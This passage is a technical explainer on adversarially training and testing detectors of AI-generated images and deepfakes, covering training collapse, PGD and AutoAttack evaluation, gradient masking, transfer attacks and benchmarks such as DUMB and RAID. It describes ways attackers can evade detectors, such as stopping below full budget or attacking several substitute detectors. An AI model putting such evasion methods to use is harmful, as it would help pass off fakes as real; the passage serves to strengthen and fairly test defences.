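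*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) suggests a reason. It proves that, for a linear classifier, a large enough budget makes zero weights optimal, as in the first part of the illustration. The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, but these usually start with weights close to zero, where the output is nearly constant. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger budgets made it harder for training to leave this region, and some runs ended with a constant classifier.

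Training is difficult partly because a tiny change in the weights can abruptly change the worst perturbation, and with it the gradient. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, the possible jump in the gradient grows in proportion to ε. They therefore raise ε gradually and then repeat the cycle. This gave better robust accuracy than a fixed ε and made the choice of learning rate less critical, without extra computation. The result directly supports ramping ε, though it does not come from deepfake detectors.

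A large learning rate can make adversarial training fail even in a linear model. In ordinary logistic regression, a large constant step size can speed up convergence, so that the loss after *T* steps shrinks roughly as 1/*T*² instead of 1/*T*. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves that under l-infinity perturbations, large steps can instead keep the loss above a fixed value throughout training. The weights of minor features oscillate, and their combined harm outweighs the benefit of improvement in the main feature.

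The illustration has 100 such minor features. At ε = 0.06, when the weight on one of them is just above zero, the average gradient pushes it down with a strength proportional to 0.01. Once the weight drops below zero, the gradient pushes it up with a strength proportional to 0.11. A large step then sends it well past zero again, and this happens to all 100 weights.

Some of the runs in Zhang and colleagues' study may have failed this way. Early stopping ended their TRADES runs because validation accuracy did not improve, but it would also end a run in which the detector needed a long time to leave the initial plateau. They do not describe a budget ramp or a search over learning rates for these runs. Their results establish that common methods with ordinary settings fail on general images. It is still unknown whether every robust detector for those images would be as bad as guessing.

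### Finding the cause

A trainer whose loss has stalled can narrow down the cause in roughly this order.

1. Check for constant outputs. Plot the scores for real and fake held-out images separately. If clean accuracy is exactly the same as accuracy under several attacks, the detector is probably giving one label to everything. High clean accuracy with robust accuracy near zero is a different fault, and the first suspects are a weak inner search or a frozen encoder.
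2. Compare the loss with the entropy of the labels. For balanced classes this is ln 2, but with twice as many fakes as real images it is about 0.64. A perturbed loss well above this level means that the detector is confidently wrong on many examples, so it hasn't yet settled into guessing.
3. Lower ε. A run at ε = 0 should reproduce ordinary training, and if it doesn't, there is a bug. Then try 1/255 and even fractions of a level, which are useless as a defence but helpful for diagnosis. In the illustration, the faint features give a robust accuracy of 88.5% at ε = 0.02 and 50% at 0.05. Recovery at a small budget fits either explanation, so it shouldn't end the investigation.
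4. Start from a good clean detector, raise ε slowly and try several learning rates. If this produces a detector that beats guessing at a budget where the original run failed, the original failure was one of optimisation. If it fails too, the question remains open, because the starting point may still have been poor.
5. Narrow the perturbation set. F-SAT's frequency band worked where free changes to the waveform had failed, and the generator's starting noise, as in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, is another option. Success with a narrower set shows that usable evidence survives those perturbations, while the excluded ones remain a threat.

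To test whether the classes can overlap, one can also train a generator to disguise both real and fake images within the perturbation budget, freeze it, and train new detectors on its output. If several different, capable detectors fail to learn, the perturbations have probably removed the evidence. If even one succeeds, that shows only that this generator wasn't good enough.

### Mixture-of-experts post-training

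In the 2026 follow-up, Zhang and colleagues try to avoid the collapse by leaving most of the detector unchanged. They observed that perturbations move images far in the feature space of an ordinarily trained detector, often into separate clusters. They therefore freeze the feature extractor and replace the two-way classifier with a four-way one, whose classes are clean real, clean fake, perturbed real and perturbed fake.

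The new classifier is a mixture of experts, a set of small networks whose outputs a further network combines. For features *z*, it computes

$$H(z) = E_s(z) + \sum_{i=1}^{8} G_i(z)\,E_i(z)$$

The shared expert $E_s$ contributes to every prediction. The other eight can specialise in different attacks, and the gate *G* sets the weight of each one.

For each training image, the software picks an attack and its settings at random and computes a new perturbation. The loss is the four-way cross-entropy plus a penalty on the difference between the outputs for the clean image and its perturbed version. These two terms conflict, because the cross-entropy is lower when the classifier tells the two versions apart. In the ablation test, adding the penalty still raised average accuracy under attack from 68.9% to 74.8%.

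On ProGAN images, the six detectors had the following accuracies:

| Detector | Clean, original | Clean, new classifier | PGD, new classifier | AutoAttack, new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 99.8% | 88.2% | 83.5% | 60.9% |
| GramNet | 99.8% | 84.7% | 82.4% | 58.7% |
| NPR | 99.9% | 92.5% | 89.4% | 59.4% |
| UnivFD | 99.6% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 61.3% |
| RINE | 99.0% | 96.6% | 79.1% | 62.1% |
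| Effort | 99.0% | 91.2% | 76.0% | 64.8% |

These are far better than the collapsed detectors, and training is faster because most of the weights stay fixed. But the abstract's statement that clean accuracy doesn't suffer is wrong for CNNSpot and GramNet, which lost 12 and 15 points. All six are only 9 to 15 points above guessing under AutoAttack.

CNNSpot's robustness depended heavily on which attacks it was trained on. When it trained only on attacks that maximise the loss, its accuracy was 96.4% without an attack, 95.9% under PGD and only 58.7% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Training only on attacks that stop near the decision boundary raised accuracy under Carlini–Wagner to 87.9% but lowered it under PGD to 35.5%. The classifier seems to learn what particular attacks look like.

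UnivFD's results support the same conclusion. Its accuracy rose from 68.1% without an attack to 80.1% under PGD on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a generator absent from training. A true worst-case attack can't raise accuracy, so PGD apparently made the images easier to classify by pushing them into a recognisable cluster.

With the 100 faint features, an attacker could exploit this by using less than full strength. At ε = 0.15, a full-strength attack gives fakes an average total of −10, while clean real images average −5. A four-class detector can learn that such a low total indicates a perturbed fake, and it catches about 84% of them. If the attacker stops at 0.10, the fakes average −5, the same as clean real images, and the detector catches only about 18%.

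Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that under strong adaptive white-box attacks, the features of perturbed images can overlap with those of clean images from the other class. Extra labels can't separate inputs whose features have become identical. The method is still a low-effort option after full adversarial training has collapsed, provided the tests include attacks on the new classifier that can use less than the whole budget.

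## Testing the trained detector

The training loss measures how well a detector performs on the perturbations that the inner step found. An attacker may search for longer, search differently or change something outside the perturbation set, so the detector needs separate tests on unseen media. The order of the tests in the table matters because the early results help to interpret the later ones. For example, a failed transfer attack is not evidence of robustness if the detector gives every input the same label.

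| Test | A bad result shows | A good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy for each class | The detector is guessing or favours one label | Any attack |
| PGD on the finished detector | Perturbations within the set still fool it | Whether a better search would succeed |
| AutoAttack | The PGD test was too weak | Parts of the defence that AutoAttack ignores |
| Attacks absent from training | The protection is narrow | Attacks nobody has tried |
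| Transfer attacks | An attacker without the weights can succeed | What an attacker with the weights can do |
| Unseen datasets and compression | The detector depends on the conditions of its training data | Future generators and platforms |

### Clean accuracy for each class

Clean accuracy should be reported separately for real and fake inputs. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 uploads, of which 100 are fake, and its detector correctly classifies 95% of each class. It catches 95 fakes but also flags 495 real uploads, so about five in six flags are wrong. Adversarial training may also lower accuracy on one class much more than on the other, and a single average would hide this.

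AUC doesn't reveal a badly placed threshold. In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) tested the CLIP-based detector UnivFD on Chameleon, a collection of fakes that people had mistaken for photographs. Its AUC was 78.8%, but its accuracy at the usual threshold of 0.5 was only 57.0%. It makes sense to set the threshold on validation data and keep it fixed for all tests. Sample size matters too. With 1,000 test images per class, chance alone makes a measured accuracy of 50% uncertain by about 3 points either way.

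### PGD on the finished detector

The most important test is an adaptive attack, which computes new perturbations against the finished detector, including its preprocessing and any rule that alters its output. PGD is the natural starting point, run for longer than in training. If training used ten steps, the test might use 100 smaller steps and ten random restarts, at an ε that a real attacker could use. Testing 1,000 images would then take about a million passes, roughly as many as one epoch of ten-step training on 90,000 images.

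Accuracy should level off as the number of attack steps grows. If it is still falling at 100 steps, the true accuracy under attack is lower than the measured figure. Testing with too few steps can overstate robustness. F-SAT, the frequency-band method for voice recordings, lost much of its measured robustness when the attack went from two steps to five.

An input should count as robust only if the detector gets it right under every attack and every restart:

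$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\min_{a}\;\mathbf{1}\big[\text{detector correct on } x_i+\delta_i^{(a)}\big]$$

The bracket is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, and *a* runs over all the attacks and restarts. Suppose two attacks each get 40 of 100 fakes past the detector, and 15 of those fakes are the same. The average attack success rate (ASR) is 40%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 65 fakes. The remaining 35% is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy on these fakes, because every search may have missed a perturbation that fools the detector.

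### AutoAttack and gradient masking

A high score under PGD can mean that the detector is robust or that PGD failed to find changes that would fool it. AutoAttack helps distinguish these cases by combining four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The others are FAB, which Kawa and colleagues used on audio detectors, and Square, which tries random changes and uses only the detector's scores, not its gradients. The detector counts as robust on an image only if it classifies the image correctly under all four attacks.

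AutoAttack is designed for classifiers with many classes, and one of its PGD versions does not work on a two-class detector because it divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. The tester has to leave out or replace that version, and should report the change. A simple replacement is to run PGD on the raw score *z* instead of the loss. For a fake, lowering *z* takes the same sign steps as raising the loss, but the gradient of *z* lacks the factor 1 − *p*, which shrinks towards zero when the detector is very confident.

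AutoAttack is not always a stronger test than ordinary PGD. When Zhang and colleagues tested the detectors from their experiments on collapse, CNNSpot trained with TRADES on ProGAN images scored 33.0% under AutoAttack but 6.5% under PGD at the same budget. AutoAttack is supposed to be the stronger attack and should have given the lower score, so some part of it probably didn't suit this detector. It is safer to run both and count an image as robust only if the detector classifies it correctly under every attack.

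PGD often fails because of gradient masking, where damaging perturbations exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them. Masking can arise by accident. Suppose training multiplies all raw scores by ten, so the fake in the opening section scores 19 instead of 1.90. No label changes, so the detector is exactly as vulnerable as before. But *p* is now so close to 1 that single-precision arithmetic rounds 1 − *p* to zero. If the software computes the gradient from 1 − *p*, PGD stays where it started and the detector looks perfectly robust. Rounding, compression or random resizing inside the detector can also hide the gradient.

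Several results point to masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than PGD with many steps at the same budget.
- An attack without gradients, or one transferred from another detector, beats PGD on the detector itself.
- Random changes within the budget fool the detector on images where PGD did not.
- Attacks stay unsuccessful even at an absurdly large budget. At ε = 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no detector can get more than half of a balanced test set right. If it seems to, the attack isn't working.

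The FreqNet detector that Zhang and colleagues trained with PGD on ProGAN images shows one of these signs. Its accuracy was 45.3% under PGD but only 29.2% under Square, which uses much less information. The PGD figure therefore overstated its robustness by at least 16 points. Attacks can also fail for reasons unrelated to any defence. FAB left the accuracy of the undefended FreqNet unchanged at 95.8%, while PGD reduced it to 0.1%.

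### DIRE and the path of the gradient

An attack can also look weak because its gradient bypasses part of the detector. This may have happened with the detector of Sun and colleagues, which classifies images by their diffusion reconstruction error (DIRE). DIRE is the difference between an image and a diffusion model's reconstruction of it. The model usually reproduces diffusion-made images more accurately than photographs, so the difference tends to be smaller for fakes.

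On the five face datasets, training on all of them together gave these accuracies:

| Dataset | Attacked, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (real) | 81.24% | 100.0% | 99.99% |
| LFW (real) | 97.66% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Selfie (real) | 98.07% | 99.77% | 99.91% |
| SFHQ (fake) | 99.73% | 100.0% | 99.99% |
| SDFace (fake) | 38.94% | 99.89% | 99.89% |

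DIRE also seemed to avoid the ResNet's collapse on general images. On DF-ImageNet, where the ResNet ended up giving every image the same label, DIRE scored 98.65% on clean images and 98.05% under attack. But its robustness transferred poorly to new data. After adversarial training on LFW and SFHQ alone, its accuracy under attack was 28.0% on CelebA and 41.1% on SDFace.

The near-perfect scores may or may not be meaningful, depending on the attack used in the test. As described earlier, the gradient in the published training algorithm skips the reconstruction. Sun and colleagues call the test attack white-box but don't say whether its gradient does too.

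Some of the results suggest that the attack missed its target. On a collection called Artifact, the adversarially trained DIRE detector was right about 57.04% of clean images and 99.40% of attacked ones. On Selfie, after training on LFW and SFHQ, attacking the images raised accuracy from 25.6% to 40.5%. An attacker is free to leave an image alone, so a search that helps the detector this much is far from the maximum. (The ResNet results for Artifact match those for LFW in another experiment digit for digit, so there may be a copying error as well.)

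Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) found in *Fragile Reconstruction* that reconstruction-based detectors fail almost completely when the attack accounts for the whole pipeline, and that adversarial training did not prevent this failure in DIRE. The high scores in the table are therefore more likely to reflect an incomplete attack than a robust detector.

### Attacks absent from training

The broadest study of adversarially trained deepfake detectors is *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, a benchmark from January 2026. The acronym refers to dataset sources, model architecture and class balance, three things that can differ between attacker and defender. The benchmark keeps the classes balanced and varies the other two.

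The five detectors are Xception, UCF and RECCE, which work mainly on the picture itself, and SPSL and SRM, which look for traces in its frequencies. The three attacks are FGSM, PGD and FPBA, all with ε = 9/255. FPBA was built to attack detectors of generated images and disturbs both pixels and frequencies. PGD takes four steps of 4/255, which together fall slightly short of the full range of 18/255.

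Each detector trains from scratch on FaceForensics++, with 80% clean images and 20% stored adversarial examples. The training, validation and test images come from separate videos. Testing uses FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF, whose fakes come from a face-swapping method not used in the training data. The benchmark includes 1,920 evaluations across all the combinations.

Its detailed results list each detector separately. Averaging them over the five detectors gives the following ASRs on FaceForensics++, for attacks computed on an original detector of the same architecture:

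| Adversarial examples in training | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| PGD | 0.1% | 31.1% | 29.5% |
| FGSM | 50.6% | 0.4% | 43.4% |
| FPBA | 52.3% | 32.1% | 1.4% |
| All three | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

Training on one attack reduces that attack's success rate to almost zero, but the other two still succeed between 30% and 52% of the time. PGD and FGSM stay within the same pixel budget, so a detector that correctly labeled every image in the perturbation set would resist both. After PGD training, however, FGSM, the weaker attack, succeeds hundreds of times as often as PGD. The detectors have probably learned what the stored PGD perturbations look like. The effect varies by architecture. After PGD training, FGSM fooled Xception 7% of the time and SPSL 43%.

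Training on two attacks gave uneven protection against the third. After training on FGSM and FPBA, the attack success rate (ASR) of PGD was 29.7%, well below the 50.6% and 52.3% after training on only one of them. After training on PGD and FPBA, the ASR of FGSM was also 29.7%, but this was only slightly below the 31.1% and 32.1% after training on only one. After training on PGD and FGSM, the ASR of FPBA was 35.7%, lower than the 43.4% after FGSM alone but higher than the 29.5% after PGD alone.

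The benchmark's summary figures average over the three attacks, which makes the narrower defences look stronger than they are. After FGSM training, the average attack success rate is 31.5%, but an attacker who chooses PGD succeeds 50.6% of the time.

### Transfer attacks

The benchmark's main results follow, again averaged over attacks and detectors. "Same" and "other" refer to the architecture of the detector used to compute the attack.

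| Adversarial examples in training | FaceForensics++, same | FaceForensics++, other | Celeb-DF, same | Celeb-DF, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| FGSM | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| FPBA | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| All three | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three, from all five detectors | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

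For the retrained detectors, the benchmark's "white box" case is a transfer test, because all the test perturbations come from the original detectors, before adversarial training. The 1.1% therefore measures how well a detector resists attacks on its predecessor, made with the same three methods as its training examples. The fall from 85.7% to 1.1% doesn't show that retraining solves white-box attacks, since an attacker with the new weights would compute new perturbations. The benchmark gives no ASR for that case, and stored examples are known to become less effective as the weights change.

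The 1.1% ASR is still useful as a transfer result. The ASR rises to 20.1% when the perturbations come from a different architecture, so the protection depends partly on which detector the attacker starts from. Including examples from all five detectors in training lowers this to 6.2%, with slightly worse results in the same-architecture case. Training on all five is a sensible choice for a defender who keeps the weights secret and expects attackers to practise on public detectors.

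A ready-made set of transfer attacks can save a tester much of the work. *RAID* provides 216,000 adversarial images, made from 24,000 originals with three attacks at three budgets and computed on a group of seven detectors. *RAID* defines "attack success rate" as the percentage by which AUC falls rather than the share of inputs misclassified, so its figures aren't comparable with those of other studies.

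All nine detectors from outside the group did worse on the adversarial images. At 16/255, DDA's AUC dropped from 93% to 34%, while the AUC of a detector built on the general-purpose image network DINOv2 dropped only from 85% to 73%.

The RAID paper states that failing its test indicates weakness, but passing it proves little about robustness. For example, a ResNet-50 detector in the paper kept an AUC of 93% under perturbations computed on a CLIP-based detector, but its AUC fell to zero under perturbations computed on the ResNet-50 detector itself. The paper recommends reporting results at perturbation budgets of 16/255 and 32/255. For a detector trained at 8/255, the 8/255 images are a fairer test, because the larger budgets allow perturbations beyond those it was trained to resist.

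Mavali and colleagues also found that transfer depends on which detector the attacker uses to compute the perturbations. PGD perturbations at 8/255 computed on another CLIP-based detector lowered UnivFD's AUC on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images from 95.9% to 15.9%. Perturbations computed on a convolutional network lowered it only to 76.8%. Attacking several detectors together was much more effective, so a transfer test should include perturbations computed jointly on a group of substitute detectors.

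Mavali and colleagues then replaced UnivFD's CLIP encoder with the adversarially fine-tuned version mentioned in the section on collapse, which keeps a perturbed image's features close to the original's. They trained only the final layer for fake detection. Under their strongest transfer attack, UnivFD's average AUC over three datasets was 0.0% with the ordinary encoder, 69.0% with one fine-tuned at 2/255 and 75.7% with one fine-tuned at 4/255. On clean images, the AUC was 91.4%, 88.4% and 84.4% respectively.

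This tradeoff seems worthwhile only if attackers don't have the weights, because the robust encoder makes transfer attacks harder but provides little protection against a white-box attack at 8/255. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the same kind of detector directly at that budget, it failed on nearly every ProGAN image under PGD, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was only about 2%. The studies used different images and measures, but the contrast is too large for that to explain all of it.

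### Unseen datasets

In the DUMB benchmark, adversarial training did not substantially reduce the detectors' performance on clean images. Training on all three attacks changed AUC from 95.4% to 95.1% on FaceForensics++ and raised it from 79.8% to 82.1% on Celeb-DF. However, although the detectors were robust on familiar images, the attack success rate on the unfamiliar images of Celeb-DF rose from 53.0% to 59.1%.

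The benchmark's ASR on Celeb-DF counts every attacked image that the detector gets wrong, including those it would have got wrong without the attack. There must be many of these, since the clean AUC is about 80%, but the benchmark doesn't report the clean error rate at the threshold. An ASR between 50% and 60% on balanced data could also come from detectors that give most attacked images the same label. Results for each class would show whether this happened.

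The Celeb-DF case also differs from the benchmark's description of it as a test where the attacker and defender have different datasets. According to the test protocol, both use detectors trained on FaceForensics++, and only the test images are new. It is therefore hard to explain why PGD computed on an original detector fooled that same detector 99.6% of the time on FaceForensics++ but only 65.1% on Celeb-DF, although the attacker had full access both times.

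The benchmark's second measure, the attack mitigation rate (AMR), is misleading in several places. It is the relative fall in ASR after adversarial training:

$$\text{AMR} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}$$

After PGD training, the ASR on Celeb-DF, averaged over three attacks, rose from 53.0% to 58.4%. This should give an AMR of −10.2%, but the published figure is +10.3%. The published calculation appears to compare the ASR for PGD alone before training (65.1%) with the three-attack average afterwards (58.4%), since (65.1 − 58.4)/65.1 is 10.3%. The same calculation reproduces all 24 published rates for detectors trained on a single attack, to within rounding.

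The error can also make a helpful strategy look harmful. FPBA training was the only strategy in the table that lowered the ASR on Celeb-DF, from 53.0% to 47.5%. That is an AMR of +10.4%, but the published rate is −4.4%. The same mismatch appears in the text, in the claim that PGD training reduced the ASR "from 99.6% to 20.2%". The ASR fell from 99.6% to 0.1% for PGD alone, and from 85.7% to 20.2% for the average of the three attacks.

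After training with examples of all three attacks from all five detectors, the ASR for other architectures on Celeb-DF rose from 55.8% to 57.0%, yet the published AMR is +2.0%, which suggests a fall. Averaging separate ratios can produce this discrepancy. For example, if the ASR falls from 20% to 5% for one detector and rises from 60% to 85% for another, the average ASR rises from 40% to 45%. But the mitigation rates are +75% and −42%, which average about +17%. Each change is divided by its starting ASR, so the 15-point fall counts for more than the 25-point rise. The ASRs before and after training are easier to interpret than any ratio between them.

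### Compression and a commercial detector

Images on social media have usually gone through resizing and compression, which can weaken both the attack and the detector. Mavali and colleagues simulated two levels. The medium level shrinks the image to 75% of its size and applies JPEG compression at quality 50. The heavy level combines blur, shrinking to half size, JPEG at quality 20 and added noise. For images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaging over four detectors without adversarial training gives these AUCs:

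| Attack at 8/255 | Uncompressed | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 90.6% | 70.8% |
| PGD on one other detector | 58.6% | 65.6% | 60.2% |
| PGD on three other detectors | 23.4% | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| The same, with random resizing | 4.1% | 11.3% | 47.8% |
| One perturbation for all images | 46.9% | 57.1% | 57.5% |
| Up to 500 queries to the target | 79.7% | 74.9% | 59.4% |

The other rows should be read against the first. Heavy compression raises the AUC under the strongest attack from 4.1% to 47.8%, but it also makes the detector worse without an attack, lowering that AUC to 70.8%. Medium compression removes much of the effect of ordinary PGD but very little of the effect of the attack that randomly resized images during its search. Someone testing a detector for a platform should therefore include the platform's processing in the attack itself, because compressing finished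 adversarial images only tests the detector against an attacker who didn't expect compression.

Mavali and colleagues also tried their strongest attack on HIVE, a commercial detector whose workings they couldn't see, using only about 100 images from each of two collections. At 8/255, HIVE's AUC fell from 100.0% to 73.8% on one collection and from 98.2% to 79.7% on the other. Its average accuracy fell much further on real images (from 99% to 52%) than on fakes (from 96% to 84%), so a test that perturbed only fakes would have missed the larger weakness.

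### Two defences without adversarial training

The same questions apply to defences that avoid adversarial training. TRIM, which Zhang and colleagues proposed after their adversarial training had collapsed, doesn't change the detector's weights but applies two rules to its output. If the output is unusually confident or uncertain, TRIM reverses the label. Otherwise, it blurs, crops and sometimes mirrors the image, and reverses the label if the output changes too much.

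TRIM's accuracy, averaged over six attacks and four detectors, was 92.0% on ProGAN images and 84.0% on GenImage. Under AutoAttack it ranged from 48.0% to 95.7%, depending on the detector and the images. On clean images, TRIM lowered CNNSpot's accuracy by only a point with ProGAN, but it lowered FreqNet's by 10 points with GenImage.

Zhang and colleagues also tested TRIM against what they call adaptive attacks, and its accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 99.4%. These were weaker versions of standard attacks, chosen to keep the detector's confidence normal and so avoid the first rule. The researchers did not optimise them against the second rule or the complete procedure. Because TRIM reverses labels, an attacker could also make the detector overconfident in the correct answer so that TRIM changes it to a wrong one. The tests leave that possibility open, so TRIM's robustness to an adaptive attacker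 is still unknown.

In *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (June 2026), Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues change the information an existing detector uses by adding up to three components. One shuffles and rotates patches of the image to break up its content, and another extracts the noise left after denoising. The third applies a frequency transform to the detector's features and computes the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis (how heavy the tails of a distribution are). They expect attackers to have little control over kurtosis in particular.

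With all three components, the detector D3's accuracy on adversarial fakes rose from 81.9% to 97.15%. The test wasn't adaptive, because the fakes came from an earlier study whose attack was designed without knowledge of the new components. That attack changes the content of a picture, such as a facial expression, without adding pixel noise. Shahjahan and colleagues excluded RAID and other noise-based images because they considered the quality too low, so the test doesn't measure robustness to the perturbations that min-max training usually targets.

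The comparison may also favour the new version of D3. Its training data included unaltered images from StyleCLIP, the face-editing system used for the adversarial test images, whereas the original D3 used its published weights. Some of the 15-point gain could come from training on StyleCLIP images, and training the original D3 on the same data would show how much. An attack computed through all three components would test the claim about kurtosis.
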